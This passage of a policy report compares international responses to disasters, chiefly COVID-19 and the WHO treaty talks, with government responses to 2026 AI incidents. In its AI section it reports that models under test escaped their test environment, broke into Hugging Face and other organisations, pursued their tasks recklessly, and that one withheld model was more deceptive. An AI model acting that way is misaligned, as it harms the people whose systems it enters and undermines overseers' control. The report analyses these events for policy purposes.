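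The later articles are similar ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In an emergency, a party "should avoid" holding far larger stockpiles than it needs. A future committee may review how parties carry out the agreement, but it must be "non-punitive" and its recommendations will not be binding. Under another article, the WHO has no power to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans, though opponents had often claimed that the treaty would give it such powers.

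The most demanding article sets up a system for Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which companies could use to develop vaccines, tests and drugs. In return, participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic, they would aim to make 20 per cent of these products available to the WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share, and the WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would then distribute the products according to risk and need.

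A smaller version of this bargain already exists for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing avian influenza samples because companies abroad were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. Governments took four years to negotiate the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, under which manufacturers promise the WHO some of their vaccines or other help.

### The missing annex

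Governments could not agree on how the wider system would work, so in 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement and left those details to an annex. No state can sign the treaty until the Assembly adopts the annex, so as of early December 2026 it had no signatures or ratifications. It will enter into force only after 60 ratifications. The Assembly has asked states to follow it voluntarily if a pandemic starts before then.

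A working group began negotiating the annex in July 2025 and was due to finish by the Assembly of May 2026. At that meeting, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, cited recent outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola as reminders of the need to finish. The EEAS's *The EU at the World Health Assembly* reports that members still extended the talks by a year. After the ninth round, in November 2026, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, but News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March. The new target is the Assembly of May 2027.

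The main dispute is over what a company must promise before it can use the data. *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries want users to sign binding contracts when they get access. These countries fear that they would otherwise give up their samples and have to rely on goodwill in the next pandemic. Indonesia said in the ninth round of negotiations that no country wanted to "depend on charity".

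Opponents of strict conditions argue that scientists need to compare sequences quickly, often in open databases, and that a company may find the sequence elsewhere without signing anything. Pakistan rejected the second argument, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). It replied that finding data is different from having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster "when they can see what comes back". The African group has proposed that countries or regions keep control of the samples and data. Manufacturers would need an access agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

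The treaty does not settle the matter, since it requires negotiators to provide for both traceability and open access to data. Negotiators have also struggled with basic terms. In September, delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The same month, the European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

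Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, gathering 60 ratifications could take years, according to Greenup and Morich (2025) in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*. A shared emergency and an established institution were enough to produce a general text, but not to settle who would give up what. The negotiators had no detailed bargain ready when the pandemic began.

### A quicker route through the old rules

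Governments made faster progress by amending the Health Regulations. They agreed on the changes in June 2024, and most members became bound by them in September 2025. The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- It is spreading widely between countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
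- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society.

States must also name an authority to coordinate their work under the Regulations. A new committee will help them comply, but it cannot punish them. A financing mechanism is meant to direct money to poorer countries, though the amendments set no amount that richer countries must pay.

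Amendments to the Regulations bind all members except those that opt out, whereas the Pandemic Agreement binds only those that ratify it. That helps explain why the amendments took effect first. They also avoided the issue of sharing vaccines, which is expensive. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying that they threatened its sovereignty, and a few other countries also opted out.

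### The dispute over where the virus came from

Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In early 2021 a joint team of Chinese and international experts visited the city and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros said the team had not examined this possibility thoroughly enough and had struggled to get data. China rejected the WHO's proposal for a second study that included laboratory audits. In June 2025 a new WHO advisory group reported that most of the evidence favoured an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had still not given the group the early genetic sequences and laboratory records it had asked for.

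The dispute damaged cooperation well beyond the scientific inquiry. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent investigation, and China soon put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and restricted other imports. American critics of the WHO accused it of protecting China, while China treated requests for data as political attacks. The American and Chinese governments both had reasons to distrust any findings. As at Sverdlovsk, the state where the outbreak began controlled most of the evidence, and nobody could force it to share that evidence.

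The Option Space lists clear attribution as one of five conditions that make an agreement after a warning shot more likely. COVID-19 only partly supports this, because governments reached an agreement without settling the pandemic's cause. But the uncertainty probably affected what they agreed to. The treaty calls for states to manage laboratory risks but gives no one the right to investigate how an outbreak started. An AI incident could raise the same problem if only one company or government held the logs.

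### The United States leaves the WHO

President Trump announced in 2020 that the United States would leave the WHO, accusing it of mishandling the pandemic and deferring to China. President Biden reversed the decision before it took effect. Trump ordered another withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) reports that Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill argued that the WHO had ignored a warning from Taiwan in late 2019 about pneumonia in Wuhan. The WHO says Taiwan's message did not mention spread between people.

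The United States had been the largest donor, giving about 1.3 billion dollars in 2022–23. The WHO cut its planned basic budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, from 5.3 to 4.2 billion dollars, and reduced its headquarters departments from 76 to 34. It also lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had in early 2025, according to 林. Other donors were also cutting aid, so the American exit was not the only cause.

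Other members filled part of the gap. In May 2025 they agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). China promised another 500 million dollars over five years, but 17 months later 林 found no record of specific payments. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China now pays the most in dues but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025. In September 2026 Tedros denied that the organisation was in crisis and said it would not need another round of cuts, according to РИА Новости's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

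The WHO has therefore survived the exit of its richest member so far, but with heavy losses. The exit was less than a year ago, and the WHO has not yet had to respond to a pandemic without American money.

### Panic and neglect

Public health officials often describe epidemic funding as a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an emergency and lose interest afterwards. Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict much the same pattern. If this description is right, preparedness funding should rise after each shock and fall before the next one.

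American spending on preparedness largely fits the pattern of brief attention. After the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress greatly increased grants for state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies. Funding for the main grant programme then fell from about 940 million dollars in 2002 to 675 million in 2020, even before adjusting for inflation. In December 2014 Congress approved 5.4 billion dollars for Ebola, but in 2016 the government moved more than 500 million of it to fight the Zika virus while Congress argued over new funding. The White House created a unit for global health security after Ebola and disbanded it in 2018, less than two years before COVID-19.

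Pledges of international funding have also fallen short of needs. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness required an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. Governments launched the Pandemic Fund that year to help poorer countries, and by the end of 2023 it had raised about $2 billion in total.

But "neglect" is too strong for some of this record. The American grants stayed well above their pre-2001 level, and the WHO's contingency fund still exists. In 2022 its members agreed to raise their dues in stages until these covered half of the WHO's basic budget, because voluntary donations are easier to cut and often come with conditions. They approved the 20 per cent rise in 2025, two years after the COVID-19 emergency ended. The description also fits funding better than rules. The 2005 Regulations stayed in force through years of low public interest,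 though governments often failed to pay for the systems those rules required.

### The durability test

| Response | Binding, or with its own staff and money? | Still working ten years on? | Used in the next emergency? | Changed the conduct that matters? | Survived a major power's hostility or exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations (2005) | Yes, without penalties | Yes | Yes, from 2009 onwards | Partly. States report more but often ignore advice on travel | So far, though the United States rejected the latest amendments |
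| WHO contingency fund (2015) | Yes, from voluntary donations | Yes | Yes, for Ebola in 2018 | Partly. The WHO can send help sooner | So far |
| WHO Health Emergencies Programme (2016) | Yes | Yes, but only just ten years old | Yes, for Ebola and COVID-19 | Partly | So far, within a smaller WHO |
| World Bank pandemic bonds (2017) | Yes, until 2021 | No | Yes, but late | Little | Does not apply, as it had closed |
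| Pandemic Fund (2022) | Yes, from voluntary donations | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Amended Health Regulations (2024) | Yes, for states that did not opt out | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early. The United States opted out |
| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Not yet in force | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early. The United States left the talks |

How much reporting has improved is uncertain because nobody can count the outbreaks that governments successfully hide. China shared information sooner in 2020 than in 2003, but it held back facts that other countries needed. Part of the improvement may come from faster laboratories and the internet, which make a large outbreak harder to conceal whatever the law requires.

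## The AI incidents of 2026 and what governments did

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar break-ins. No injuries were reported. Governments have had only a few months to respond, and their clearest joint response so far is an agreement between the United States and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents. By comparison, governments are still negotiating the last part of the treaty prompted by COVID-19, seven years after the disease appeared.

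### An alarm in April and an order in June

The first AI alarm of 2026 came in April, before any accident had happened. Governments and security specialists were worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations.

In June President Trump issued an executive order that provided for voluntary testing of AI models. The order came before the July break-in, so it cannot have been a response to it. The alarm over Mythos is a plausible cause because it came only two months before the order, but timing alone is weak evidence.

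### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that it had detected an intruder in part of its systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an AI agent, a program that can pursue a goal through many steps by itself. The agent moved through several internal systems over a weekend and left a log of more than 17,000 events.

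The known harm was small. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and was still checking whether its customers or partners had lost data.

Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were until OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. OpenAI was testing the models internally and had relaxed their usual restrictions because they were supposed to be in an isolated environment. Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber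 incident". By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the models had affected more outside organisations than it first reported, including customers of other companies that host AI systems (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026).

The public learned within five days who was responsible, but only because OpenAI came forward. After Chernobyl, Swedish scientists could trace the fallout to its source without a Soviet admission, but a computer break-in may leave outsiders nothing comparable to measure. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might have suspected a criminal gang or a foreign government.

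Existing safety measures also hampered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Rules that made such models harder to obtain could therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

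### More companies, and long delays

Other disclosures followed over the next ten weeks.

| Developer | What its models did | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during security tests | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
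| Meta | Broke into one company during a security test | Meta disclosed it on 5 August |
| Google | Broke into three companies during a security test in May | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI | Entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September |
| Apparently OpenAI | Tried and failed to break into a US Education Department website | Transluce, a research lab, reported it on 25 September |

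Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. It had disclosed a fourth by September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

These incidents became public in a misleading order. Google's break-ins happened in May, about two months before the one at Hugging Face, but became public two months after it. The Australian government announced the entry into its portal fourteen weeks after it happened, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and Ortutay reports that no personal information was involved. But a foreign company's AI had entered a government system without permission, and the government had to wait for the company's explanation before it could explain this to its citizens.

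People also disagree about what the incidents mean, and some critics of the industry see them as ordinary security lapses by careless companies. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases provide good evidence for this view, because the same contractor, a start-up called Irregular, was involved in the tests. Irregular linked Meta's incident to a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. A series of announcements can therefore look like independent warnings when they partly reflect one mistake.

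Others worry about how the models behaved once the mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic's assessment supports both views. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. But Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Governments that blame the test setup will want better-run tests, while those that blame the models' behaviour have more reason to control which models companies may build.

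### How much attention the incidents got

The break-in at Hugging Face partly meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it was sudden and unusual and pointed to greater harm to come. But no town had to evacuate, no group of victims appeared on television, and it took a second announcement to establish what had happened. On its own, the break-in seems unlikely to change what governments work on.

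Later disclosures kept the subject in the news. Ortutay's timeline for the Associated Press has seven entries between 21 July and 28 September. The first three fall within sixteen days. The other four came after a gap of more than six weeks, within an eleven-day period that included a US–China summit. This is closer to the pattern that DeLeo and colleagues described, in which experience of the same problem accumulates, than to a single shock.

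A count of announcements measures how much news there was but is little guide to how much the public cared. Concern about AI was already widespread before the incidents. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. A high figure in late 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that the incidents had changed minds, unless it departed from that earlier trend.

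The better evidence of attention comes from leaders. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes how prominent people in technology and politics increasingly called for stricter regulation in the weeks before the September summit. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in November, but their meeting was part of an annual summit of Pacific economies and would have taken place without any AI accident.

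### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI made the fastest changes. On 25 September it said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, though it found no sign that they had compromised any. On 26 September it announced a pause in training its most advanced models, and on 28 September it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar" for safety. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

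These steps set OpenAI back in a competitive market, and no law appears to have required them. The incidents almost certainly explain the timing of the training pause, which came one day after a disclosure. It is less certain that they explain the shelved release, because the model's test results also gave OpenAI a reason to hold it back. Public scrutiny may have made the company less willing to overlook those results.

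OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost one product and some weeks by shelving the earlier model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which would be a more lasting change. But a company can relax a standard it set for itself, and may want to if its competitors don't adopt the same one. American nuclear operators dealt with that problem jointly through INPO, whereas the AI companies mostly responded publicly with separate investigations and announcements.

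### Proposals in Congress

Members of both parties in Congress have worked on AI legislation in 2026. One proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have backed another bill. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, has held talks with two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and John Thune. As majority leader, Thune largely decides what the Senate votes on.

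A bill binds nobody unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it, and talks cannot bind anyone until they produce a text. Until then, these efforts are symbolic responses, as described in the first section, however strong their wording. Trump's position is also an obstacle. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

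Some of the ideas are older than the incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing of the most advanced AI systems in September 2025, ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face. If Congress now passes a similar requirement, the incidents may explain why an existing idea succeeded, which is the sequence Kingdon described.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face case shows a need for better information-sharing requirements, since American law did not clearly require OpenAI to report it. A California law in force since January 2026 does require large developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it could exclude a break-in that hurts nobody.

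### Whether Europe's reporting law applied

The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which places special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents. Providers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty took effect in August 2025, nearly a year before the Hugging Face break-in.

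OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

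The case is hard to classify because it involved two models. A provider's duties under Article 55 begin once it has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The argument for a duty to report is stronger for the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Arnold and Llerena describe only the first as unreleased. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that the test became a real-world test when the models reached other companies' computers, and OpenAI could reply that it had not intended this.

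An accident that involved only unreleased models would be easier to exclude from the law. This gap is awkward because companies often test their most capable models internally for some time before release, and the law would apply most clearly only after that testing.

Another gap is that no EU reporting deadline obviously applies when a model does something nobody intended but the damage is hard to identify, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells companies how they can meet their duties under the AI Act. TNW reports that the code's deadlines include five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In the wiki case, AI agents had taken over a German website, but they stole nothing and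 nobody had shown any measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report anyway, and nobody has said publicly under which duty.

The code also covers only companies that sign it, and Meta refused in July 2025. The Act still applies to Meta's models in Europe, but its requirement to report incidents "without undue delay" leaves more room for argument than the code's specific deadlines. The 1986 nuclear notification convention is similarly vague, but unlike the convention, the Act lets the Commission investigate and fine providers.

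### What the United States and China agreed in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The weekend before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on an incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides also held their first dialogue on AI within their existing trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

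Late on 25 September, the White House published a list of summit results that included two on AI. The United States and China had set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and they had agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two points the next day. Earlier on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

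The two governments issued separate official summaries, which differ slightly. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's version keeps "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", and China's State Council said "in November". The 1963 hotline agreement, by contrast, was a joint text that settled the practical details.

The governments have not answered the most practical questions. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

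In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government portal in June. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing could reasonably have suspected American intelligence. A quick message might have helped, but only if the US government knew what had happened. American companies may have no duty to report such events, so the people operating the channel could have nothing to pass on.

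Even if a government had full information, other governments would need to believe its warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow it. If an American official explained a break-in as an accident during testing, China would have to take the word of a rival and of a company that had just lost control of its models.

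### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. According to EconoTimes, China's public summary did not list those areas of work, so at that point they were American expectations.

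Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting mentioned no specific safety mechanism.

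The next day, Bessent described a more definite result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The statement does not define a major operation or involvement, and outsiders would find it very hard to check whether either army complied. It also builds on a November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

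It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. As of 17 November the governments had still not announced a date, and there seems to have been no public report of a separate session since. Officials may have counted the leaders' meeting as the promised dialogue, or met without publicity. If they missed the date, they failed to keep the dialogue's first commitment, which was also the easiest to keep.

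In the same week, both countries showed where they were less willing to cooperate. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The US put the chip rule into legal effect on its own, while the joint measures still depended on further talks.

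### The United Nations' two new bodies

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, almost a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who are meant to review the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss that evidence and their own policies. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

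Neither body can bind a state, inspect a company or order anyone to report an incident. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", meaning they may describe a problem but not tell governments what to do about it. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels had little power but mattered because governments could use their findings to tighten an existing treaty, whereas the AI panel has no such treaty to work with.

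The incidents have not visibly changed Trump's or Xi's position on global governance. In September 2025, before the incidents, the US representative told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump took much the same position in Shenzhen fourteen months later. Xi's appeal for shared rules repeated one he had made, according to EconoTimes, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, one day after Hugging Face's announcement and four days before OpenAI accepted responsibility.

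### Caused by the incidents, or already under way

The US–China agreement is the hardest of these responses to explain. Its timing suggests that the incidents mattered, since the two governments agreed on the channel about two months after OpenAI's announcement, in a week when Australia and OpenAI disclosed further cases. The channel's subject also matches what had just gone wrong.

But there are other explanations. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, although they set up no regular talks afterwards. Both governments wanted results to announce from a state visit, and an incident channel was easy to agree to because it did not require either of them to limit its AI companies. They could already discuss it at the trade consultations. Alarm over Mythos could have led them to a similar agreement even if the July test had gone as planned. The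 passages on AI in the two announcements mention no particular incident.

The governments would probably have held some kind of dialogue on AI in 2026 anyway. The incidents more plausibly explain why they added a channel for warnings and did so in September. If so, the incidents influenced the agreement's timing and part of its content, much as the Cuban missile crisis did for the 1963 hotline. The evidence is weaker for the 2026 agreement, though, because the reasons for it come mostly from officials' public statements, while historians can now read many of the internal records on the hotline.

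The agreement also fits a pattern from the earlier cases, in which rivals accept a measure that requires them to give up little but reject limits on what they may build. Trade officials are handling much of the follow-up, which could help because they already meet regularly. But their involvement also ties the AI talks to disputes unrelated to safety, so the talks could stop if the tariff truce collapses. Whether the truce lasts appears to depend on a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

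The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). This could make the AI channel more useful, since an AI incident that looked like an attack would quickly involve both armed forces. But it also suggests that the AI channel was part of a broader effort to reduce the risk of misunderstandings, which again makes it harder to measure how much the incidents contributed.

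### The durability test

| Response | Binding, or with its own staff and money? | Still working ten years on? | Used in the next emergency? | Changed the conduct that matters? | Survived a major power's hostility or exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (June 2026) | Its testing is voluntary | Too early | Too early | Too early | Does not apply, as it is domestic |
| OpenAI's pause and shelved release (September 2026) | No | Too early | Too early | Partly. It held back one model and released another in November | Does not apply |
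| Bills and talks in Congress (2026) | Not unless they become law | Too early | Too early | Too early | Does not apply, as they are domestic |
| EU duty to report incidents (2024 law) | Yes, with gaps for unreleased models | Too early | Yes. OpenAI reported two incidents | Unclear | Too early |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | No public sign of binding terms, staff or a budget | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |
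| US–China AI dialogue (September 2026) | No | Too early | Does not apply | Too early | Too early |
| US–China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | No public sign of binding terms | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Cannot bind states | Too early | Does not apply | Too early | Too early. The United States opposes global AI rules |

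The European reporting duty does best on the questions that can be answered so far, but it is also the response that the incidents did the least to cause. The evidence that it changed companies' conduct is ambiguous, because OpenAI also told the public and might have told the AI Office without being required to. A better test would be a company that had more to lose by reporting and a good argument that the law did not apply.

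## What separates the lasting responses from the short-lived ones

The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel about two months after OpenAI said its models had broken into another company's computers. Governments have rarely responded to a disaster so quickly, but quick responses do not always last. The table compares that agreement with the main responses to twelve earlier events. "Lasted" means a response had legal force or its own resources and still worked after ten years.

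| Event | Response | Time from event to agreement | Result on the durability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War, 1939–45 | UN, IMF and World Bank | Agreed before the war ended | Lasted, and partly changed conduct |
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | International control of atomic energy | Never agreed | Failed |
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | IAEA | 11 years | Lasted, and partly changed conduct |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Moscow–Washington hotline | 8 months | Lasted. Leaders used it in some later crises |
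| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 9 months | Lasted, but testing moved underground |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO, the US industry's inspection body | 9 months | Lasted, and probably changed conduct |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | Yearly reports on biological sites | 7 years | Lasted, but many states do not report regularly |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | Visits to biological sites | 13 years | Lapsed within a few years |
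| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | US right-to-know law | Under 2 years | Lasted, and partly changed conduct |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | ILO convention | 8½ years | Lasted, with about twenty members |
| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 2 years 4 months | Lasted, and changed conduct |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions | 5 months | Lasted, with mixed use in emergencies |
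| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | Lasted, without penalties |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Action Plan | 6 months | Not binding. The IAEA absorbed the work |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Vienna Declaration | Nearly 4 years | Not binding |
| SARS, 2002–03 | International Health Regulations | About 2 years | Lasted, and partly changed conduct |
| Ebola, 2014 | WHO emergency fund and programme | 1 to 2 years | Lasted so far |
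| Ebola, 2014 | World Bank pandemic bonds | 3 years | Closed in 2021 |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Amended Health Regulations | 4½ years | Too early |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years | Too early. No state can sign it yet |
| AI incidents, 2026 | US–China incident channel | 2 months | Too early |

The speed of a response and the number of deaths are both poor guides to whether the response lasts. The hotline took eight months and has lasted for decades, while the Action Plan after Fukushima took six months and was never binding. Bhopal killed thousands of people and led to a treaty that few countries joined, whereas the Cuban missile crisis killed very few and led to two lasting agreements.

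Six other conditions might explain the differences: harm that crosses borders, clear attribution, an existing agency, a ready proposal, little sacrifice required of the major powers, and an organised group that keeps pressing for action.

### Six conditions against the record

Chernobyl and SARS both harmed several countries, and both led to binding rules within about two years. Three Mile Island's damage was confined to the United States, and the accident led to no treaty. COVID-19 is the worst fit for the idea that harm across borders produces agreement, because it killed people in almost every country and its treaty still has no signatures. Every government had a reason to negotiate, but the pandemic left richer and poorer countries with different demands. Two governments may also reach agreement without any actual harm if they feel equally threatened, as the United States and the Soviet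 Union did during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962.

Clear attribution seems to matter less than one might expect. Two cases fit the idea that it helps produce a lasting response: Chernobyl, which Swedish scientists traced within hours, and Sverdlovsk, where a false explanation held for more than a decade. The ozone hole fits worst, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the hole. Governments replaced a partial cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out only after scientists had proved the cause, so attribution may affect how strict the rules become more than whether negotiations succeed. Attribution is clearly not enough by itself, since governments rejected the main proposals that followed Hiroshima and Fukushima even though nobody doubted what had happened in either case.

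An existing agency mostly saves time. The IAEA had drafts and experts ready after Chernobyl, and the WHO had both after SARS. The Option Space, the newsletter that studied warning shots, argues that without the IAEA, governments would probably have taken years to find a forum that both Cold War blocs trusted. It cites the nine years states spent negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but that treaty was far more complex than a promise to give warning, so the comparison exaggerates how much time the IAEA saved.

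The Option Space also mentions the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which took only 14 months. Its supporters left the UN's usual disarmament forum, where any state could block a decision, and went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. Willing governments can therefore move fast without an agency if they do not need the major powers. Fukushima is the hardest case for the condition that an agency already exists. By 2011 the IAEA had 25 more years of experience than at the time of Chernobyl and a safety treaty that its members could amend, but it could not get those members to accept a binding change.

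Most of the lasting responses drew on proposals made before the event. These include the hotline, the Chernobyl conventions, the 2005 Health Regulations and the WHO's emergency fund. The biological weapons protocol fits this pattern worst, because its text was nearly complete and even the anthrax letters of 2001 did not revive it.

Ready proposals are also easy to find in retrospect, since advocates are always writing them. In several cases, the one that succeeded was a reduced version of a proposal governments had already refused. The hotline succeeded once the two sides separated it from general disarmament, and the test ban succeeded once it left out underground tests.

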